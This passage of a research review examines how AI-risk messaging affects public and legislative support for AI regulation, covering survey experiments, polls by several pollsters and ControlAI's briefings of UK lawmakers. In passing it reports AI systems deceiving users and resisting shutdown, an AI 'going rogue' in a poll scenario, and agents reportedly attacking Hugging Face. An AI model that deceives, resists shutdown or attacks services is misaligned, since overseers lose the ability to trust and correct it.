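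These ratings are a weak test of whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. Someone can give bias, job losses and extinction a 9 each, but the critics are concerned with attention, which people have to divide. Asking about bias by name also reminds people of it. Participants in the first two experiments also ranked the outcomes, which would be a stronger test, but the article's main text does not include the ranking results.

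People may also not have used the scales very literally. They rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as the impact of immediate harms, although human extinction would surely be worse than misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi measured policy support by asking about a petition for responsible AI development in February and about AI governance and policies in May. The main text reports neither result, and the researchers dropped both questions in June. Their article is good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, but it doesn't show whether the warnings help win support for a law.

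In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this finding but points out that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms. Researchers could test this by comparing grants, hearings and regulators' workloads before and after the 2023 warnings, but it would be hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT.

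### Fearful and hopeful articles

A smaller experiment did measure how warnings of catastrophe affect policy support. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

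The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the fearful article rated the existential risk from AI a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to answer 1.

Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Support was higher among people who read any of the three articles than in the control group. It was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences among the three could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that hope raises support more than fear does.

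Feelings of hope may not explain the hopeful article's result. People who felt more afraid were more supportive of regulation, and the hopeful article frightened people less. It seems to have made up for this because readers found it more credible and thought regulation would be more effective. This is plausible, since even frightened people have little reason to want an agency they expect to fail. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a correlational study, also found that support for legal regulation depended largely on whether people thought the policy was adequate. People who took an interest in AI and looked up information about it knew more about European Union rules, but were not directly more supportive of them.

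For a six-month pause in some AI development, however, the fearful article raised support the most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want a pause. A hopeful message might therefore help a campaign for an agency but hurt one for a pause.

The fearful and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months.

Roniger admits to testing too many things without strong hypotheses. The experiment used only one article of each kind, and the articles differed in more than emotional tone. Republicans saw more risk than other people but supported regulation less, so persuading people of a danger may not be enough to win their support if they distrust government. No group read about jobs or children, so the experiment cannot show whether extinction is a better campaign subject than nearer harms.

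### What warnings about nearer harms do

Researchers have tested warnings about nearer harms on larger samples. In a May 2024 survey of 3,165 Americans, some people read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. One warning was that students might stop learning to write. Others read a similar article about AI's benefits, and a control group read only a definition of AI.

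The article about risks made people rate AI's likely impact on these areas 0.80 points lower on a seven-point scale, but it raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The article about benefits made people 0.40 points more optimistic and had no significant effect on support for regulation. This suggests that people can become more optimistic about AI and still want the government to regulate it.

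Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Reading that AI uses a lot of electricity and adds to carbon emissions lowered participants' view of AI's environmental impact by 29.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points, from an average of 41.7 in the control group. A message about AI saving energy lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, but that could be due to chance. The messages had almost the same effect whether they came from a scientist or a journalist.

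The environmental warning also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. This is some evidence that worries about AI reinforce one another, although the question did not mention extinction.

The largest of these experiments was about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement in which a fictional politician warned that AI and automation would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points.

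| Experiment | Subject of the warning | Effect on beliefs or concerns | Effect on policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock news articles, May 2024 | Jobs, health care, safety and education | AI's impact rated 0.80 points lower (scale of 1 to 7) | Importance of federal regulation up 0.21 points (same scale) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Electricity use and emissions | AI's environmental impact rated 29.4 points lower (scale of −100 to 100) | Environmental regulation up 5.4 points (same scale) |
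| Battiston and colleagues | Jobs and working conditions | 12.1 percentage points more people mentioned job losses | 6.7 percentage points more people wanted politicians to intervene |

In the first two experiments, support for regulation moved only about a fifth to a quarter as much as beliefs about AI did.

Battiston and colleagues also offered participants a choice of three petitions on Change.org. Those who had read the pessimistic statement were no more likely to agree to sign one, and the optimistic statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign any. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did.

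None of these warnings was mainly about extinction. An earlier experiment came a little closer. Some participants read a single sentence warning that AI is dangerous, will disrupt lives and could end humanity. Of those participants, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who didn't read the warning. A full argument for extinction risk could have a much larger effect.

### Before and after the Harvard talk

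Greg Kestin and Nate Soares tested the effect of a full argument at their Harvard event on March 11, 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About half of the roughly 180 attendees answered the survey both before and after the event.

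The 20-point rise in respondents' median estimate of existential risk makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
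| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two experts changed their answer.

Without a control group, it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to persuasion. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey, and 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the study's two authors. The surveys had no questions about any law. Before the talk, 93% of respondents already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with only about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, so the audience was unusual even for Harvard.

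Other studies also measured the same people before and after a message. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes one in which everyone, in the United States and the Netherlands, saw the same material. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about AI risks, and every story increased their concern. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, concluded from a pilot study of 100 people that influencing views on AI risk is "highly tractable". This kind of study can overstate a message's effect, because participants remember their first answers and can often guess how the researcher hopes their views will change. The randomized experiments suggest that concern is fairly easy to raise for a few minutes, but that support for regulation is harder to change.

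### Why support for regulation moves so little

One reason is that support is already high, which leaves little room for a message to raise it (a ceiling effect). If 80% of people support a law, even a message that wins over a quarter of the rest would raise support by only five points. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, so no message could add more than 14 points. Support is also strong in other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to rate different designs for AI regulation. On average, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint.

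When nearly everyone already agrees with a statement, a poll that reports only total agreement can also miss changes in how strongly people feel. At Harvard, agreement with the extinction statement rose only from 93% to 96%, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Turning mild supporters into strong ones may help a campaign more than winning over the last few opponents.

The ceiling is only part of the explanation. In the experiment on jobs, 36% of the control group did not want politicians to intervene, so support could have risen by more than 6.7 points. The average in the environmental experiment was also well below the top of the scale.

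Another explanation is that a warning describes a problem without showing that a particular law would solve it. In the environmental experiment, the message about how AI could save energy in buildings raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, almost three times the warning's effect on support for regulation. The subsidy followed directly from what the message described. Roniger's results fit this explanation, since the hopeful article made regulation seem more likely to work.

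Support also depends on how the policy is described. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across versions of the question. That 19-point gap is much larger than the effect of any warning in the randomized experiments, though some versions may have described different policies. A campaign might gain more support by describing its bill well than by opening with a warning.

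Beliefs about risk could still matter over a longer period. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. This is a correlation, and cautious people may want stricter rules for everything. But we would also expect this correlation if beliefs formed over years influence policy views more than a short article does.

### One reading and a real campaign

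The effect of a single message may not last. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months after the first survey and found no difference between the groups in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or which policies they preferred. The second survey was much smaller, with perhaps 750 people in each group. It would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect but could easily have missed one half that size. The American presidential election and the fall of Germany's government also happened between the two surveys, which may have made people forget the paragraph they had read about robots.

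Battiston and colleagues note that, in earlier research, reminders had shorter-lived effects than new information. If that applies here, the effect of an extinction argument might last longer than that of a warning about jobs, because the argument is newer to most people. It might also fade sooner, because little in daily life would remind them of it. Hoes and Gilardi, Roniger, and the Harvard survey provide no evidence either way, since none of these studies included a later follow-up.

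A real campaign can repeat its message, which might keep the effect from fading, but it can't make anyone pay attention. The mock-article experiment excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on the page, and most voters will spend less time than that on a leaflet.

Opponents will also reply to extinction warnings. The experiment on jobs gives a rough idea of the effect of hearing both sides. A balanced statement about AI's possible benefits and harms increased demand for intervention by 4.0 points, compared with 6.7 for a purely pessimistic one. In politics, the reply may come from someone voters already trust, as with Trump's "hoax" post, and it may have millions of dollars behind it. A more realistic experiment would have people read an extinction warning followed by a reply from their own party.

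### Why message rankings can give a different answer

Existential risk came last in the MaxDiff ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, yet extinction headlines changed people's beliefs in the experiments. These results are consistent, because a message can change people's beliefs without being the one they find most compelling.

In Hoes and Gilardi's study, extinction headlines made an AI catastrophe seem more plausible to participants, who still consistently thought that AI was more likely to cause immediate harms. A message could similarly change a voter's beliefs even if the voter found another message more compelling. Someone who is already certain that AI will destroy jobs, and has never heard a serious argument that it could cause extinction, might choose the message about jobs as the most compelling because it matches what they already think, but reading it would not change their mind.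 They might rank the extinction message last and still come away thinking that extinction is slightly more likely than before.

Neither method has yet shown which argument wins the most support for a particular law. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three experiments on support for AI policies, with 7,867 Americans in total, but all the messages were about bias. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the design of the regulation, not the argument for it. It would be more useful to test different arguments for one bill, such as Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal for federal testing. Researchers would randomly give people an argument about extinction, jobs or children, or no argument, then ask whether they supported the bill and how much it mattered to their vote. They would ask again a few months later.

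## How firm is public support for AI regulation?

Most Americans want some regulation of AI, and pollsters have found that majority with nearly every wording they have tried. Support for any particular rule is much less firm. In a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 63% of likely voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred the same ban to mandatory safety standards.

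### Eight questions about oversight

The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11 and asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. In five questions, respondents had to choose between two approaches. In each of the other three, they read a description of one proposal and an argument from each side, then said whether they supported it.

| Proposal | Alternative | In favor | Against |
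|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Companies must test models before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% |
| More active government safety review | Focus on helping companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | Rely mostly on companies' own tests | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
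| Formal review process before release | Oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government experts test for national security risks | Oppose | 59% | 23% |

Respondents favored oversight in every version of the question, by at least five to two. The spread in support is only partly an effect of wording, because the proposals also differed. Companies would test their own models in the version that got 71%, while government experts would do the testing in the version that got 59%.

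The most lopsided result, 78% to 8%, came from the least demanding question. The standards option was described as preventing people from using AI to make bioweapons and preventing AI from evading human control. The no-regulation option listed no benefits, such as cheaper products or faster medical research. According to the institute's report, most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but this one did not. The other four forced choices had more attractive alternatives to oversight, and support for oversight was 9 to 16 points lower.

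The AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation as well as polling on it. Its announcement of an earlier survey, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), includes a quotation that voters "want lawmakers to act". The June report also overstates some results. According to one heading, at least 65% of Republicans supported every oversight measure tested, but in the full results, published in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 62% supported required review and 61% supported government-led standards. The institute did publish every question in full, so readers can check its claims.

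### How the alternative changes the answer

The ban in the survey would have made it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research showed that it would be safe. It beat no regulation by 63% to 17% and lost to mandatory standards by 66% to 21%. At least 42% of voters therefore chose the ban in the first pairing but not in the second. Most people who picked it apparently wanted some kind of rule and took the only one on offer. (A September poll for Politico, in which 48% favored a pause and 31% did not, fell between these results.)

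A set of questions about local data centers shows how this works. Each question offered two of three options: no new data centers in the community, data centers with no AI-specific rules, and data centers whose AI systems had to follow safety rules.

| Choice | Ban | No AI rules | AI rules | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no AI rules | 57% | 21% | – | 22% |
| Ban or AI rules | 38% | – | 47% | 15% |
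| No AI rules or AI rules | – | 6% | 73% | 20% |

Support for the ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included rules, even though the wording of the ban was identical and the same voters answered both questions. Voters could have answered both sincerely without changing their minds. A voter who likes regulated data centers best, a ban second and unregulated data centers least would pick the ban in the first question and the regulated data center in the second. A voter who wants no data center on any terms would pick the ban both times, which at most 38% of voters did.

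The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes "majority support" for a data center with rules, but that majority appeared only when voters had no option to refuse the data center. When they had that option, 47% accepted it.

The poll also doesn't show which rules persuaded people, because the option combined safety and security requirements with transparency and help for displaced workers. It didn't mention electricity bills or water, which are among the most common reasons for opposing data centers. Residents at a town meeting who were offered AI safety rules but no protection from higher bills might be less supportive than the poll suggests.

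### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, which is called agreement bias or acquiescence. They may be polite or in a hurry, or they may never have thought about the subject and see nothing wrong with the statement.

The institute's highest figures came from questions that invite this. Voters saw three statements and said whether they agreed with each. Of those surveyed, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch, 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. None of the statements mentioned a drawback or an opposing argument. The one about Congress also called the risk serious, so a voter who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to look into it had no good answer.

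The 82% is hard to reconcile with the 21% who chose a ban over standards. Both policies would stop companies from building more advanced AI until someone had shown it was safe, although the ban differed in being a legal prohibition and in covering anything more powerful than today's systems. Much of the 61-point difference probably arose because the agree-or-disagree version offered no alternative.

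Another survey shows how easily people agree with conflicting messages. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports on a poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. Respondents read five quotations without the speakers' names. Forty-four percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man." But 35% agreed with David Sacks that the United States should clear away red tape so that its AI companies can win, and only 21% disagreed. Slightly more respondents agreed (32%) than disagreed (31%) with the investor Marc Andreessen's view that developing AI is a moral obligation. Some people may sincerely want both faster construction and tougher rules, but agreement bias would also produce this pattern.

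A pollster can measure the bias by showing half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 82% of one half agreed that companies must demonstrate control before building AI smarter than humans, and 30% of the other half agreed that companies should be free to build it first. The two figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% of people would have agreed with whichever version they saw. The institute did not run this test, but its forced-choice questions avoid the problem because they have no "agree" option.

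### What other pollsters find

Very few Americans want AI to go unregulated, according to polls with different methods and sponsors. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), respondents ticked every AI policy they would ask policymakers to adopt, and 8.7% chose doing nothing. In the AI Policy Institute's forced choice, 8% picked no regulation. Third Way's *Proceed with caution* reports even lower shares, from 3% of daily AI users to 6% of people who don't use AI.

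Many people who like AI also want rules for it. In Annenberg's first survey, in February and March, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country still said the government had done too little, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

People are less enthusiastic about specific policies when they have to pick them from a list than when they are asked about each one directly. In the Verasight survey, 39.9% picked the most popular idea, a tax and dividend. A voter who would say yes to mandatory testing if a pollster asked may not think to demand it.

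The Institute for Family Studies poll is useful because support varied sensibly from one question to the next. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people, in a national sample and six states. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. The survey also asked when a company should face major fines or penalties:

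- 70% said it should if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide.
- 70% said it should if the AI gave instructions to a terrorist.
- 69% said it should if the AI went rogue and shut down a power plant.
- 58% said it should if the AI caused a major error in a legal case.
- 43% said it should if the AI gave a student incorrect study help.

The drop to 43% suggests that people were judging each case, not just punishing AI companies whenever they could. They were about as willing to punish a company for a rogue AI or help with terrorism as for a teenager's death, although messages about children usually do better than messages about catastrophe.

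In an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. These results support the institute's findings about concern, but they are weaker evidence about regulation because people rated each goal separately.

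### Weakly held opinions

Many voters have never considered the policies in these polls. In June, 64% supported a law to make permanent the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, but the institute had to explain what the center was before asking. The result is a fair guide to how people respond after reading a paragraph of explanation, though a paragraph from an opponent might turn them against the law.

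People are especially unsure who should do the regulating. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. Although more people prefer federal leadership, the AI Policy Institute found that only 16% would bar state AI laws, and 62% told Toscano and Stone that states should be free to regulate AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters were split over who should be in charge: 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Around six in ten therefore chose some part of government, in line with the 62% who preferred government-led standards in June.

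Daron Shaw, who helps run the Fox poll, warned in June that attitudes to AI regulation "remain fluid", according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). Two Annenberg surveys, taken four months apart, offer a partial check because 1,241 people took both. The share who said the government had done too little barely changed, from 65% to 68%. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% over the same period, so public opinion on AI could shift in that time.

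A total can stay the same while people switch in opposite directions. Annenberg therefore calculated how well each person's first answer predicted their second, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The correlation was 0.55 for data centers and 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, compared with 0.66 for how often people used AI. So views of AI's impact were about as consistent as people's reports of their own AI use. The correlation for the question about regulation would matter most here, but Annenberg did not publish it.

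### Would people accept the costs?

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of Americans surveyed wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

Many people already think AI is moving too fast, so they may not mind if regulation slows it down. The prospect of losing to China is a harder test of their support. Swartz (2026) found in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters still wanted stricter regulation when the question warned that China might take the lead. In September, however, CBS News found that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down and also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.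 Both could happen only if China slowed down too. Some of Swartz's respondents may have said they would accept losing the lead because they didn't believe it would happen.

A question that named real costs might read like this:

> A proposed law would require independent experts to test the most powerful AI models before release. It would delay new models, including ones used by doctors and programmers, by about six months. Subscriptions would cost about $5 more a month, and a Chinese company might release a similar model first. Supporters say testing could prevent a disaster. Opponents say the tests might miss the real dangers. Would you support or oppose this law?

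The pollster would randomly vary the delay and the price. If support was 65% with a one-month delay and 45% with a one-year delay, legislators would know roughly how long a delay voters would accept for the sake of caution. None of the polls described here included a question this specific, so they show that people accept the idea of a trade-off but not how long a delay or how high a price they would tolerate.

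### Which reasons divide the parties

The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", which is true of its broadest questions but not of several others. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), for example, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

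| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must test models before release | 72% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |
| Restrict exports of AI technology to adversaries | 61% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |
| Government experts test for national security risks | 56% | 65% | AI Policy Institute |
| Set shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 49% | AI Policy Institute |
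| Coordinate regulation with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | Fox News |
| AI will harm the environment | 58% | 37% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Republicans respond more to security. In AP-NORC polling, they were also more likely than Democrats to call competing with China and growing the economy highly important goals for AI policy. Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental damage. A bill to test AI for cyberattack and bioweapon risks can attract both parties, but it may lose Republican support if it gives authority to an international body. Adding limits on energy use would probably appeal mainly to Democrats.

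Support also depends on who is in charge. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to support testing when companies had to do it. When government experts did the testing, support was 16 points lower among Democrats but only 7 points lower among Republicans. Democrats may not have wanted the Trump administration inspecting AI models. In May, the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by ARI, an advocacy group, found that 77% of Republican voters supported pre-release testing described as a plan Trump was considering. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 57% of Trump's MAGA supporters were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, making them one of the few groups with a confident majority. Under a Democratic president, federal testing might have more support among Democrats than among Republicans.

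The same loyalty could explain the 22-point gap in the Annenberg survey. A Republican who wants AI companies to test their models may still be reluctant to say that a Republican administration has done too little.

Republicans may also have started to follow Trump's opposition to a slowdown. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, after Trump had called the fears a hoax in a post, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. The pollsters used different samples and questions, so this is only weak evidence of a shift. However, a CBS News poll taken just after that post found that views on AI did not closely follow party.

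### Are older or younger people more worried?

Poll results conflict more on how concern about AI varies with age than on almost anything else. The AI Policy Institute found older voters far more worried than younger ones, while AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older.

| Source | Position | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | More concerned than excited about AI | 41% (ages 18–34) | 73% (65 and over) |
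| Fox News | Urgent for the federal government to address regulation | 69% (under 30) | 84% (65 and over) |
| YouGov | AI is advancing at about the right pace | 28% (under 45) | 18% (45 and over) |
| ABC News | AI is bad for society | 65% (under 30) | 53% (40 and over) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will have a negative impact on the country | 47% (ages 18–29) | 30% (65 and over) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 74% (ages 18–29) | 70% (65 and over) |

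People can expect harm from AI without looking to the government for help. In Fox's December 2025 poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want AI to develop more slowly, but younger voters also leaned toward letting the tech industry oversee itself. Five months later, the same pollsters found that younger voters saw less urgency for federal regulation.

This doesn't explain the AI Policy Institute's result, since its question was about concern, not government. The problem may be its sample, which came from panels of people who volunteer for online surveys and included only 215 respondents under 35. The detailed tables (AI Policy Institute, 2026) show that these voters supported mandatory testing by only 46% to 32%, compared with 83% to 4% among those 65 and over. Given a choice between data centers with and without AI rules, 16% of the youngest group chose no rules, compared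 with 3% to 5% of each older group. Young people may be more relaxed about AI, but careless answers would also pull the results toward an even split. The institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks, but the checks may not have caught everyone who answered carelessly.

Annenberg and ABC News both surveyed randomly selected panels and, like Gallup, found young adults more pessimistic about AI. Most likely, younger Americans now expect more harm from AI, while older Americans are somewhat more supportive of federal action. The young people in the institute's survey were also likely voters, who may differ from other people their age.

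### What makes people support regulation

Academic studies agree that people who see AI as risky are more likely to want rules. They disagree about politics and trust.

Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries, asking people to compare pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in three features: whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally. By averaging over many pairs, the researchers estimated how much each feature helped a proposal.

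Safety mattered most. A proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation, with win rates of roughly 56% and 44%. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, which pulls these rates toward 50%, so the split must have been closer to 60 to 40 when the aims differed. That gap is still far narrower than 78% to 8%, because people were choosing here between two kinds of regulation, not between regulation and none.

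The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. Americans preferred government rules but had no clear preference between national and international ones. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms.

Older, richer and better-educated people were more likely to agree that AI requires regulation, as were people who knew more about AI. Left-right ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. But *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in American data from 2023 that people who trusted the government more tended to support regulation more, while those who trusted AI companies more tended to support it less. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between these findings. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing AI development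 and banning advanced systems, which would require a government capable of enforcing the rules, whereas people can easily distrust the government and still agree that AI "requires regulation".

Politics may also matter more in some countries than in others. *Understanding support for AI regulation*, based on a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany, found that support for legal requirements did depend on political orientation.

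Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary respondents with elites, whom they defined as highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. Both groups preferred safety to innovation, but elites did so less strongly. Elites also had a stronger preference for government rules over company rules. Most legislators and their advisers would count as elites by this definition, so they may underestimate how much voters care about safety.

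## What persuades legislators to take AI risk seriously?

Legislators pay more attention to AI when someone explains it to them, and stories work about as well as facts. In Britain, more than a hundred politicians signed a statement about extinction after a campaign of private briefings, although political staff had predicted that nobody would. There is much less evidence that this kind of persuasion changes laws, and the British campaign had not changed any by autumn 2026.

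### Emails to 7,300 offices

The strongest evidence comes from *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), which reports a field experiment that tested messages on people during their normal work. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random.

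Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral information and included a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Half the versions of each type presented AI as a matter of economic and technological competition, and half as a social and ethical issue.

All the emails invited the office to a webinar for state legislators. Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar or attended it. Factual information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories by 34%. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to the facts and 134 to a story. They treat the two as equally effective.

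The economic and ethical versions also did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff report that this was true in both parties. Offices responded more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and resources. The difference in resources is a problem for campaigners, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need outside information most.

A click takes a second and may have come from a junior aide. It shows that the subject line and text interested someone, but not that the legislator agreed with the message, remembered it or voted differently. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when an email about AI was more of a novelty, and neither of its frames was about extinction.

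Research on other subjects suggests that getting legislators' attention and winning their support are separate problems. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes a study in which policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use research when the sender had personal experience of substance use. But *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could make state legislators less supportive of childcare policies. A story about a wrongful arrest might likewise persuade a legislator's office to attend a webinar without making the legislator more supportive of AI regulation.

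Facts may not be enough to persuade legislators either. *Limits of Lobbying* describes an experiment in which lobbyists changed a legislator's position when they took the legislator's staffer to dinner, but not when they met the staffer in the capitol building. Expertise alone did not reliably change what legislators did in either of the two earlier studies the paper discusses.

### Briefings in the British Parliament

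ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti runs, has taken a more direct approach by briefing politicians. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that the group held between September 2024 and February 2026. ControlAI met the politicians in 126 of these and only their staff in the other 14. MPs in the House of Commons made up 42% of those briefed, peers in the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

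ControlAI asked each politician to support a short three-paragraph statement. The first paragraph cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders who have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI is a global priority. The second says that specialized AI benefits science, medicine and growth, but that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. The third is a call for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

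By February 2026, more than 100 politicians from across the political spectrum had signed ControlAI's statement. The staffers and MPs who first saw it had all said that nobody would sign something with the word "extinction" in it, and García Martínez at times believed they were right.

García Martínez says the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters had no colleagues to point to. The number then grew steadily as the briefings continued. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing ControlAI to other politicians, and meetings became easier to arrange.

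García Martínez also describes the message as spreading "faster and faster", but the growth in signatures slowed after the first 100. ControlAI went from no supporters to 100 in about a year. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported just over 100 in December 2025, and the total reached 125 roughly five months later, in early May. In late July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, supporters were still describing the coalition as "over 125". Campaigners may have been spending more time on debates and draft laws by then, or they may have already reached the politicians who were easiest to persuade.

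Politicians at the briefings were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so. This fact is close to the center of the argument that people could lose control of AI, and it contradicts the idea that AI only does what people program it to do. One politician interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and García Martínez now brings up practical next steps earlier. The question fits the experiments on voters, who supported regulation more when they thought it would work.

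García Martínez found that the meetings differed little by party, despite expecting otherwise. Party mattered less than a background in computer science, an interest in problems that need international cooperation (such as climate change), or having a child who works in technology.

### Testing ControlAI's record

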